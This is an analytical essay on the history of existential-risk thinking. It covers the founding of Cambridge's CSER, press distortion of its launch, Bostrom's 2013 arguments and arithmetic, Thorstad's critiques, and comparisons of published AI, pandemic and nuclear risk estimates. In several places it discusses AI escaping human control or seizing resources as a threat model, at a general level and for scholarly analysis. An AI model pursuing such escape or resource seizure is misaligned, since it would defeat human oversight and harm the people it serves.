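2. They are nevertheless essential to us, because they make us who we are and account for our success.
3. Technology is likely to let us escape the biological limits, either by changing our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

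He supports the first by pointing out that the human brain had to evolve from what earlier animals had, run on limited energy and fit through the birth canal. These constraints give no reason to think that the result is the best possible mind. He illustrates the second by comparing human intelligence to Mount Fuji. People have lived on the mountain for hundreds of generations, and its height has let them dominate the country around it. If the third proposition is true, technology may soon reshape the mountain or raise higher ones elsewhere. The one thing that has stayed the same throughout human history would then start to change unpredictably.

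Price expected the most resistance to the third proposition, and he answered several objections to it. One was that nobody knows what intelligence is. He replied, much as Chalmers had, that what matters is what intelligence does, especially whether machines could control their environment better than we control ours.

The same reply applies to the idea that computers will always lack something human. Perhaps no machine will ever write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but it might not need to do either to be dangerous. Price's example is an automated furniture factory that seizes resources people need, much as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might.

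Price gives two answers to people who point to AI's disappointing record. The first, like Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI, is that people can study the brain and so should be able, in principle, to reproduce what it does. He grants that the task might prove too difficult, or that evolution might have reached some fundamental maximum, but asks whether his opponents would bet their grandchildren's lives on it. His second answer is to ask them how far AI could get, whether to the level of a fish or of an early mammal. Wherever they set the limit, they must say what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price has no idea what that could be.

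These replies work well against anyone who is certain that machines will never rival us, but they are much weaker as reasons to expect it soon. Even if nobody can name an insuperable obstacle, there may be many ordinary ones that each take decades to overcome. The challenge about fish and mammals also assumes that machines gain abilities in the same order as evolution produced them, but computers beat the world chess champion long before any robot could cross rough ground like a goat. And a factory that could take resources from people trying to keep them would have to be very good at planning and predicting human behaviour, which an opponent can doubt machines will achieve without bringing up philosophy or the sublime.

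Price's conclusion is modest enough to withstand most of these objections. He claims only that there is cause for concern, and that it makes sense to think about what to do if intelligence "escape[s] from the head". But his three propositions can't show how AI ranks against other hazards, because they are only about AI. His zoologist could accept all three and still rank designer bacteria first because they are closer.

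Price ends with a comparison he credits to Tallinn: wearing a seat belt is sensible even if an accident is unlikely and even though seat belts occasionally make things worse. The comparison fits the founders' request for a small share of Cambridge's intellectual resources. But it holds only if research on these dangers would usually help, as seat belts do, and Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute had put that in doubt.

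### How the centre became a story about robots

The University of Cambridge's announcement of November 2012 dealt mainly with AI. Roughly half of its twenty or so paragraphs concerned AI, and none was specifically about biotechnology, nanotechnology or climate change. It opened with I. J. Good's 1965 paper, then covered the intelligence explosion, Tallinn's remark about cancer, and the fate of the gorillas. Price, the only founder it quoted directly, had come to the subject through AI and warned of a "Pandora's box" moment.

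Yet the University's announcement lists AI last among the hazards, after biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, preceded by the word "even". The writer seems to have thought AI the most surprising item, which would explain why it needed the most explanation. Readers could easily take the length of that explanation as a measure of AI's importance.

Many journalists went further. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture from the film *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* reported that the centre was for "Terminator studies". Legge (2012), in *Will machines kill mankind?*, an article in the *Independent*, described a centre looking into superintelligent technology alone. By contrast, Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*,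 wrote for *New Scientist* about several hazards and gave none of them special prominence. These are the hazards that each text lists as the centre's concern:

| Text | AI or robots | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | Climate change | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' statement | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| University of Cambridge | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| BBC | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
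| Fox News | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Legge | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Coghlan | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |

The BBC left AI out of its list of hazards, although its headline and picture were only about AI. Fox News put AI first among the "four greatest threats" to humanity, a phrase that does not come from the founders' statement. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) seems to have merged the two versions. It also referred to a group of four but used the BBC's hazards, so despite its headline it omitted AI from the dangers the centre would study.

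Journalists also changed what Price had said. The BBC reported that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Inquirer Technology's *Cambridge to study technology’s risk to humans* (2012) gives his full remark, which was that "dismissing the concerns is dangerous" because we don't know how serious the risks are or what the timescale is. He was talking about machines that are "not malicious" but whose interests do not include us, which is almost the opposite of an uprising. Fox News quoted him as saying that we risk yielding control of the planet to indifferent intelligences, but he and Tallinn had presented nearly the same sentence in The Conversation as the pessimists' view.

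One participant in the forum discussion checked 16 news stories, a small sample taken from links that other people had chosen. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only the *New Scientist* story had no Terminator picture and no reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In his post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Sandberg explains that the contrast between staid old Cambridge and wild future threats makes a good story. He says journalists illustrate it with familiar images, even when the researchers have explained that the real danger is quite different, and other journalists then copy the result and distort it further. He feared that readers would dismiss the whole subject as silly. Rees complained to WNYC Studios that the risks with the most journalistic appeal "may be the least probable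 ones", though he was amazed at how positive the response had been.

The founders had wanted publicity. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the coverage resulted from a deliberate and well-organised campaign, and he was pleased that the term "existential risk" was spreading. Many people may well have concluded from the headlines that Cambridge scholars considered AI the greatest threat to humanity, but the headlines are poor evidence that the scholars held that view.

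### The centre after the headlines

When the announcement appeared, the centre had no premises, employees or long-term funding. By the summer of 2013, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities had agreed to host it, and Tallinn had given seed money. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its acting manager while keeping his post at Oxford. In January 2013 the centre and the Future of Humanity Institute applied jointly to the European Research Council for a grant to create "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid reached a late stage but failed, as did another to a British research council. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that reviewers had ranked the European bid highly, but that it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

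The centre's first postdoctoral researchers started work in September 2015, nearly three years after the headlines. CSER's *About us* lists risks from AI as one of four research subjects, alongside biological risks, environmental risks, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. In a later interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then the centre's executive director, began his list of dangers with nuclear war and climate change. He called AI "something of an x factor", because existing systems were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe but systems twenty to fifty years later might be.

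CSER may have put more of its effort into AI than this division suggests. In 2015 it helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, signed by thousands of researchers, supporting work on safe and beneficial AI. The following year it launched a separate Cambridge institute for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years.

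## Did Bostrom's 2013 paper put AI first?

About three months after Cambridge announced its centre, Nick Bostrom, one of the centre's advisers, published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* in the journal *Global Policy*. He argues that reducing existential risk as a whole should come before almost every other way of helping humanity. He treats AI as one of several sources of that risk. He doesn't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is or compare it with an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

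Bostrom called an early version "The Concept of Existential Risk". In December 2011 he gave a rewritten draft a much stronger title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom 2011). Neither that title nor the final one mentions AI. The abstract hardly changed between that draft and the published paper, so the milder final title does not seem to reflect a milder argument.

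### Why existential risk comes before other causes

As in 2002, Bostrom judges a risk by its probability, its severity and the number of people it threatens. Because existential risks also threaten nearly all future generations, they are worse than any other kind of risk with the same probability. But a likely famine could matter more than a very improbable existential catastrophe, unless the loss from the catastrophe is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else.

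Bostrom argues that the harm of an existential catastrophe would be that large because it consists mainly of the loss of the future. The two world wars and the Spanish flu hardly show on a graph of world population over the last century. An existential catastrophe would show clearly, but the drop in population would be the smaller part of the harm. Parfit makes the same point by comparing nuclear wars, and adds that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

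To put a number on the loss, Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He then gives three estimates of how much life the future could hold:

| Where people live | Main assumptions | Size of the future |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
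| Across the reachable universe | One habitable planet per thousand stars, each with a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ years of life |
| In computers | Each star powers computers that run emulated human minds | 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives |

The first figure is 10¹⁶. A population of a billion lasting a billion years would live 10¹⁸ years in total, enough for 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A billion is only about a seventh of the world's population in 2013, so the billion years is the more demanding assumption.

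The other two figures both imply roughly ten billion billion stars. They differ because Bostrom's second estimate allows for an average of a million people per star, while in the third a single star can run 10²⁵ minds at once. (He also equates 10⁵⁴ years of life with 10⁷¹ computational operations. At his rate of 10¹⁷ operations a second, these would run one mind for 10⁵⁴ seconds, so he seems to have confused seconds with years.)

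### Checking the sums

Bostrom estimates the value of reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.999999%. That is a millionth of a hundredth, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying it by 10¹⁶ lives gives 10⁸, or a hundred million lives, which is the paper's figure.

In *Existential Risks FAQ*, a shorter introduction for the public, Bostrom (2013) works through the same example and gets ten billion lives, a hundred times too many. He may have treated a millionth of a percentage point as a millionth.

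His other example begins with the 10⁵² lives of people in computers:

1. Suppose this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct. That leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives.
2. Suppose somebody reduces existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰.
3. The reduction is then worth 10³⁰ lives.

In both the paper and the FAQ, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his own assumptions give 10³⁰, so he understates his case by a factor of ten billion.

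The mistake in the FAQ matters more because it obscures a limit to the argument. Bostrom writes that one might conclude that "even the tiniest reduction" of existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. But if humanity stays on Earth, a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, which is less than a billion, and not the ten billion given in the FAQ. The conclusion therefore depends on counting possible future lives in space colonies or minds in computers.

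### Maxipok

Bostrom turns the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If one policy would make the next century much richer and leave a 90% chance of an OK outcome, and another would leave the century poor but raise the chance to 91%, maxipok favours the second.

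Bostrom distinguishes this rule from the better-known one of choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Some risk of extinction remains whatever people do, so the worst result is always extinction. Bostrom jokes that, under that better-known rule, everyone should start partying.

In an earlier passage, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, he had put the idea more bluntly, telling utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" He reasoned there that even a slight effect on whether humanity ever colonises space matters more than any effect on when. In 2013 he called a delay of several million years brief. This reasoning would justify postponing superintelligence for a very long time to make it slightly safer, provided nothing else destroyed humanity in the meantime. But it would not justify giving up AI for ever if that kept humanity from reaching technological maturity,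 because permanent stagnation is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe.

### The passages on AI

AI appears in the paper in several different roles:

| Subject of the passage | What Bostrom writes about AI |
|---|---|
| The largest sources of risk | Advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence appear to carry significant existential risks |
| Neglected research | Machine superintelligence is the first of five important areas, before nanotechnology, totalitarianism, the shutdown of a simulation we live in, and synthetic biology |
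| A flawed future | Machines without consciousness replace people, leaving a wealthy world with nobody to enjoy it |
| Decline from a good start | Competition among many machine intelligences gradually ruins humanity's prospects |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity never gains abilities such as creating sentient, superintelligent minds |
| Safety at technological maturity | Superintelligent advisers help a civilisation to foresee and prevent disasters |

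In the last two passages, AI is something worth having. The others describe dangers, but Bostrom gives no probability for any of them.

The passage on neglected research comes closest to a ranking. Bostrom fears that new money for the subject would go to "relatively minor risks" that established disciplines already know how to study. He considers the five areas in his list far more important. This puts AI above some other hazards, but not above the other four areas. He doesn't say which risks are minor, though natural hazards are the most likely candidates, since he thinks they are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction within a century. He also doesn't explain the order of the five areas. Machine superintelligence comes first in this list, but machine intelligence comes last in the list of the largest sources of risk.

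Bostrom gives a reason to worry less about nuclear war but draws no conclusion about AI from it. He writes that even if civilisation collapsed completely after such a war, one might expect people to rebuild it. Anyone who thinks the collapse would be permanent has to explain why, for example by arguing that the war might destroy a resource needed for recovery or that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly.

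AI is also hard to place in his classification. By "humanity" Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not only our species. In a forum discussion of the 2011 draft, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity", one reader pointed out that this would include an unfriendly AI. Another doubted that such a machine would be alive. If such a machine does count, and it killed everyone and flourished afterwards, humanity would not be extinct in Bostrom's sense. The result could still be a catastrophe, but only if the machine's future were worth far less than ours could have been. Deciding that takes a moral judgement, which isn't needed for an asteroid that leaves nothing intelligent behind.

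### Hazards and remedies in the FAQ

In the FAQ, Bostrom answers the question "What are the biggest existential risks?" by writing that there appear to be significant risks in synthetic biology, nanotechnology weapons and machine superintelligence, in that order. He adds that there "might also be" significant risk in a longer list of hazards, including nuclear arms races and climate change.

This wording seems to put AI in a leading group of three, ahead of nuclear weapons, whereas Bostrom's 2002 order had nuclear war second and AI fourth. But such differences shouldn't be given much weight, because totalitarianism and the shutdown of a simulation are in the FAQ's longer, more tentative list and also among the paper's five most important areas. He adds that some of the biggest risks may not yet have been discovered, which is hard to reconcile with a definite ranking.

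Both texts estimate only the total risk from all hazards. Bostrom says that people who have studied the subject typically put this risk at 10–20% this century. In the paper he supports this range with the Oxford survey's median of 19% and the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century. The survey was informal, and the Stern Review chose its figure to calculate how much weight to give the future. Bostrom admits that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable one could be much higher or lower.

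Bostrom argues that a lack of good figures is no reason to feel safe. If you couldn't tell whether a cave had a hungry lion inside, it would be sensible to stay out. Even a scientific analysis that finds a tiny risk may contain a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand is seriously flawed, and in those cases the chance is one in a thousand. The real risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because its dangers are hard to measure, but it applies equally to nanotechnology or any other poorly understood hazard.

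Bostrom does not put AI first as a use for money either. In the paper, he suggests that the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk may be to fund research on a wide range of risks and countermeasures. In the FAQ, he names two practical projects, tracking asteroids and running an underground refuge, and considers the refuge somewhat more cost-effective. He says it could protect people from plagues, nuclear winters and several other disasters, but doesn't mention AI among them. His example of a technology that it makes sense to stop or delay is biological weapons. He does mention the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on superintelligence, alongside groups with a broader interest in existential risk.

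### Readers with other moral views

The enormous numbers depend on counting people who do not yet exist. About seven billion people were alive in 2013. If only they matter, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an average of 70 people rather than a hundred million. Reducing it by a whole percentage point would save 70 million, so someone with this view could still care a great deal about existential risk. But they would have to compare work on it with work on malaria or poverty by asking what each project costs and how likely it is to succeed.

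Bostrom answers that many other moral views also support preventing existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them, and many religious believers would object to the destruction of God's creation. These are good reasons to protect humanity, but they do not show that a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than a billion lives. Bostrom accepts that the priority of existential risk "may vary substantially among different moral theories". In the FAQ, he asks whether we should instead help people who need help now, and says that the easy answer, to do both, may be the correct one.

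### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Even people who count future lives fully may hesitate to base every decision on very small probabilities. Suppose a donor can save a thousand people for certain, or take one chance in 10²⁰ of securing a future with 10⁵⁰ lives. The gamble is worth 10³⁰ lives on average, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If a trillion donors each took a separate gamble like this, the chance that any of them would succeed would be only one in a hundred million. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such chances outweigh any ordinary good. Bostrom says in a note that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for the moral theories he uses, but he doesn't discuss them.

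*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, replies that the argument does not depend on tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. He may be right, but the chance that a particular donation makes the difference could be tiny even if humanity is quite likely to survive. The worry about fanaticism is therefore much more serious for a single donor than for a government programme that might reduce the risk by a percentage point.

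It is also very hard to know whether an action with such a small effect makes catastrophe more or less likely. Bostrom himself warns that efforts to prevent speculative dangers can backfire. People might use those dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security services or restrictions on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk. By the same arithmetic, a project with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving the future and a slightly larger chance of ruining it is enormously harmful.

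### When the danger continues

Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity has to survive more than one century. Bostrom gets his figure of a hundred million lives by assuming that if humanity avoids catastrophe now, it can expect to last the full billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million.) If the risk is now 20% per century, humanity would have to cut it by a factor of about a hundred thousand and keep it there.

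If the risk stayed at 20%, the expected number of future lives on Earth would fall from 10¹⁶ to four billion. The table applies Thorstad's method to Bostrom's example, in which somebody reduces this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point:

| Risk in every later century | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| None | 100 million |

The same correction changes cost estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable case that Thorstad examines, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If, in addition, the programme reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, more than the roughly $100 that the best global health charities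 spend to save a year of life. But if total risk is only 1% per century, that $250 falls to about $13, so the result depends heavily on the total risk, which nobody knows.

Thorstad also doubts that 10¹⁶ lives is a cautious estimate. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman. That would reduce Bostrom's hundred million lives to at most 300. Such a projection is uncertain, however, because it assumes that fertility will stay low for centuries.

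In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad concludes from this reasoning that if every century has the same value and the same risk, removing all the risk from the present century is worth exactly one extra century of human life, whether that risk was 2% or 20%. A higher risk means more danger to remove, but also a shorter expected future. Bostrom's estimate of 10–20% makes existential risk look more urgent, but if the risk stays that high in later centuries, the future he wants to protect will probably be short.

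### Reaching safety

A defender of Bostrom can reply that the danger will not last. Thorstad agrees that this is the best reply, but says it works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares somebody who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with somebody who has the same chance each day this year. The first person has good reason to spend a lot on safety, but the second will almost certainly die before the year ends and might do better to enjoy the time left.

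He applies this to humanity by supposing that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead of two, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

Bostrom had already given three reasons to expect humanity to be safe once it reaches technological maturity in good order. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone if people had settled many others. Fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover. And people would either be superintelligent themselves or have superintelligent advice.

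*Space settlement and the time of perils*, another reply to Thorstad, develops the first of these reasons. With enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a few of them survived. But the reply acknowledges that trying to settle space might create worse risks than those we already face. Any plan that relies on new technology for safety has to address this problem. Thorstad gives the example of machines for deflecting asteroids, which people could also use to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

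Thorstad also considers whether growing wisdom or wealth would end the danger. Humanity might become more patient and united, but he sees no sign that this would make the risk thousands of times smaller. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption benefits them less and less. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model, consumption causes existential risk, while people who fear AI and engineered diseases think the cause is technology.

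In a note, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because superintelligence is one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting safety. If only superintelligence could provide lasting protection, that would support Muehlhauser's view that work on AI should come first because it could remove the other risks. Bostrom does not make this argument in his paper, though the paper contains most of what the argument needs.

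## When did published estimates put AI above other hazards?

Bostrom's 2013 paper estimated only the total risk from all hazards. Ranking AI by probability requires separate estimates for AI and other hazards. The 2008 Oxford survey gave these, but AI tied for first with nanotechnology weapons. AI seems to have first ranked alone at the top in a February 2015 report, which gave it a probability range starting at zero. The philosopher Toby Ord published a much clearer ranking in 2020.

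### Two publications of 2014

In September 2014 seven researchers, including Bostrom, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a Future of Humanity Institute brief for policymakers. They discussed synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), distributed manufacturing (making goods, including weapons, without central factories) and artificial general intelligence (AGI). They cited a survey in which leading AI researchers saw a 7% chance that advanced AGI would turn out extremely badly, but they gave no comparable figure for the other three technologies. They wrote that synthetic biology and AGI in particular threatened the survival of the human race, which makes AI one of the two most serious risks of the four.

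They also had a practical reason not to rank the four. They thought governments could assess all of them in similar ways and would often need similar policies, such as a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously. Proposing such a contact point does not require knowing which technology is the most dangerous.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, comes closer to putting AI first. In the preface he calls the problem of controlling a superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". But he gives no probability of an AI catastrophe that could be compared with one for nuclear war or engineered disease. He may also have called the challenge the most important partly because he expected a great deal of good from a superintelligence with the right goals.

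### The report of February 2015

Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute were the main authors of Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015). They estimated the chance that each hazard would have an "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They also estimated the chance of reaching an "infinite threshold", a lesser disaster that could start a chain of events ending in one of those outcomes. These are their figures for the next hundred years (two hundred for climate change):

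| Hazard | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |

The middle of AI's range, 5%, is fifty times the next-highest figure for infinite impact and a thousand times the figure for nuclear war. For the threshold, though, 5% only equals the figures for four other hazards. Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI the same range in both columns because most experts assumed that an AI powerful enough to pass the threshold could probably also end civilisation for good. The respondents of 2008 apparently saw AI in the same all-or-nothing way.

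Pamlin and Armstrong did not commit to AI being the most likely danger, since their range for it starts at zero, which allows it to be the least likely. They called AI the global risk people knew least about, and warned that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of whom had "a passion for AI". In the Global Challenges summary, they described their probabilities as placeholders, assembled from existing estimates to encourage others to produce better ones.

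Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report was probably the first published source to give AI a higher figure than every other hazard it listed. It is the earliest such entry in Aird's (2020) *Database of existential risk estimates*, which collects dozens of figures going back to 1993. John Leslie and Martin Rees appear there only with estimates of the total risk. The main doubt concerns Alexey Turchin's Russian-language book *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, which he was working on in 2008. Aird lists Turchin's figure for nuclear war, roughly 1%, but none for AI. If Turchin gave AI the highest figure, he did so several years before the 2015 report. He may not have put much weight on that figure, since in a later post, *A map typology of human extinction risks*, he calls the numbers on his chart of hazards "more or less arbitrary".

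### Ord's figures and the tournament of 2022

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) clearly ranked AI above other hazards. According to Aird, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in ten from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, and about one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He gave nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each, and asteroids and comets one in a million. His total for all hazards was one in six. Ord wrote that the numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude and were neither precise nor completely objective.

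This ranking puts AI first by probability. AI probably also ranks first by expected loss, because every existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's potential, so none of the others is likely to be three times as bad as one caused by AI. The ranking does not show where an additional dollar would do the most good.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved far more people. The participants were specialists in each hazard and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The forecasts covered the risk, before 2100, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years and of extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

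| Source | Method | Outcome | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges | Assembled existing estimates | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Ord | One philosopher's judgement | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament specialists | Medians after debate | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
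| Tournament superforecasters | Medians after debate | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Tournament specialists | Medians after debate | Over 10% of people dead | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Medians after debate | Over 10% of people dead | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% |

Both groups in the tournament thought AI the most likely of the three hazards to cause extinction, though the specialists' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought nuclear war much more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The specialists' estimates are harder to compare because each comes from specialists in that hazard. If AI specialists exaggerate the dangers of their hazard more than nuclear specialists do, AI could rank first for that reason alone. The superforecasters' ranking does not have this problem, but they earned their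 records mostly on political and economic questions over short periods, and there is little evidence that they can foresee new technology eighty years ahead.

Ranking AI as the most likely of these dangers is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely to destroy us, and someone can accept Ord's ranking while thinking his estimates are far too high. In a 2020 critique of *The Precipice*, James Fodor estimated the risk from unaligned AI over the coming century at 0.05%, as Aird records, which is a two-hundredth of Ord's figure. That was still far above the 0.0002% chance he gave to extinction by an engineered pandemic. Fodor said that nobody should take these numbers very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord.

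### Why the figures cannot simply be lined up

The largest differences arise because people were estimating different things. Ord's figure covers only unaligned AI. It excludes, for example, a dictator who uses an obedient machine to conquer the world, though such a concentration of power was one of the main concerns in the 2014 policy brief. In a 2016 survey, published in 2017, AI experts gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. This is not directly comparable to the 5% from 2008, because the later respondents were asked to assume that such machines would arrive and were given no end date. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 10%, also in Aird's database, is an estimate of how much failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future, which is closer to an expected loss than to a probability. Christiano added that he had made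 the number up and would give a different one if asked again.

Even definitions of "extinction" vary widely. The forecasting site Metaculus counts an event as near or complete extinction if it kills at least 95% of people within 25 years. In a population of eight billion, that could leave 400 million survivors, about eighty thousand times as many as the tournament's definition allows. Predictions on the site suggested an 18% chance of a catastrophe this century and a 3.7% chance of near or complete extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, which draws on similar forecasts, gives about 17% and 1.9%. The two sources nearly agree about catastrophes but differ by a factor of two about near-extinction, where forecasters have less evidence.

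The different lengths of time the estimates cover matter less. If Ord's 10% were spread evenly over the hundred years to 2120, about 8% would fall before 2100. On the same assumption, Pamlin and Armstrong's two-century figure for climate change would halve to 0.005% for one century, equal to their figure for nuclear war.

Different methods can produce very different estimates, so the gap between AI and engineered disease depends on which sources are compared. Aird lists an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that biological warfare or terrorism has about two chances in a million of causing an existential catastrophe in any year. That comes to roughly 0.02% over a century, while Ord gave engineered pandemics 3%. Ord's figure for AI is about three times his own figure for engineered pandemics, but about five hundred times the figure from Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

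The estimates are also not independent. Aird warns that many of the people who made them had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. Ord was an author of the 2014 brief and helped prepare the 2015 report, whose organisers held one of their two workshops at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg, who had run the 2008 survey with Bostrom, was also involved in the 2015 report. The estimates of 2008, 2015 and 2020 therefore show how opinion developed among overlapping groups of people, rather than three separate groups reaching the same conclusion. Armstrong's views seem to have differed from what he published with Pamlin. In a 2014 interview he wavered between a third and a half when estimating the chance that humanity would not survive AI, although some of those figures may have assumed a true superintelligence.

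Aird's database misstates the 2015 report's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, a hundredth of what Pamlin and Armstrong wrote. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found that existential risk researchers often still relied on badly made estimates when sounder ones existed. They recommended structured methods of questioning experts. CSER's *Key concepts*, a guide to the databases that grew out of their work, advises readers not to repeat the numbers as facts or combine them without checking how they interact.

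Some recent writers doubt that such probabilities are worth collecting. The online essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that conclusive evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but argues that governments still have to prioritise and cannot do so by attaching numbers to speculation. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk. He allows that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods for handling uncertainty that do not require a probability. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* still reports experts' judgements of likelihood where they exist, for hazards including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered biology.

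These doubts apply more to the sizes of the estimates than to how they rank the hazards. Ord, the tournament's specialists, its superforecasters and even Fodor put AI above engineered disease as a cause of extinction or an equally permanent disaster. But a policymaker usually needs to know the size of a risk, because a 10% risk and a 0.05% risk call for very different sacrifices.

### Price on why scientists ignored the subject

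The estimates do not explain why opinion moved. Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre and has since retired, discusses this in *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024). He recalls that in 2011 the risk that AI might escape human control was "a fringe topic". When he arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge in February 2012, some of the hosts feared that the subject was too "way out" for their series.

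The ideas were not new, but Price thinks that concerns about reputation had kept them at the margins. Scientists are under pressure to work within accepted theories, and they risk their own standing by taking a disreputable possibility seriously. Few people then look into it, so it stays disreputable. Early on, Price told Rees that some of the topics they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey", and Rees agreed, saying that this was why the project was important. The founders then used the reputations of Cambridge and their supporters to make the topics respectable.

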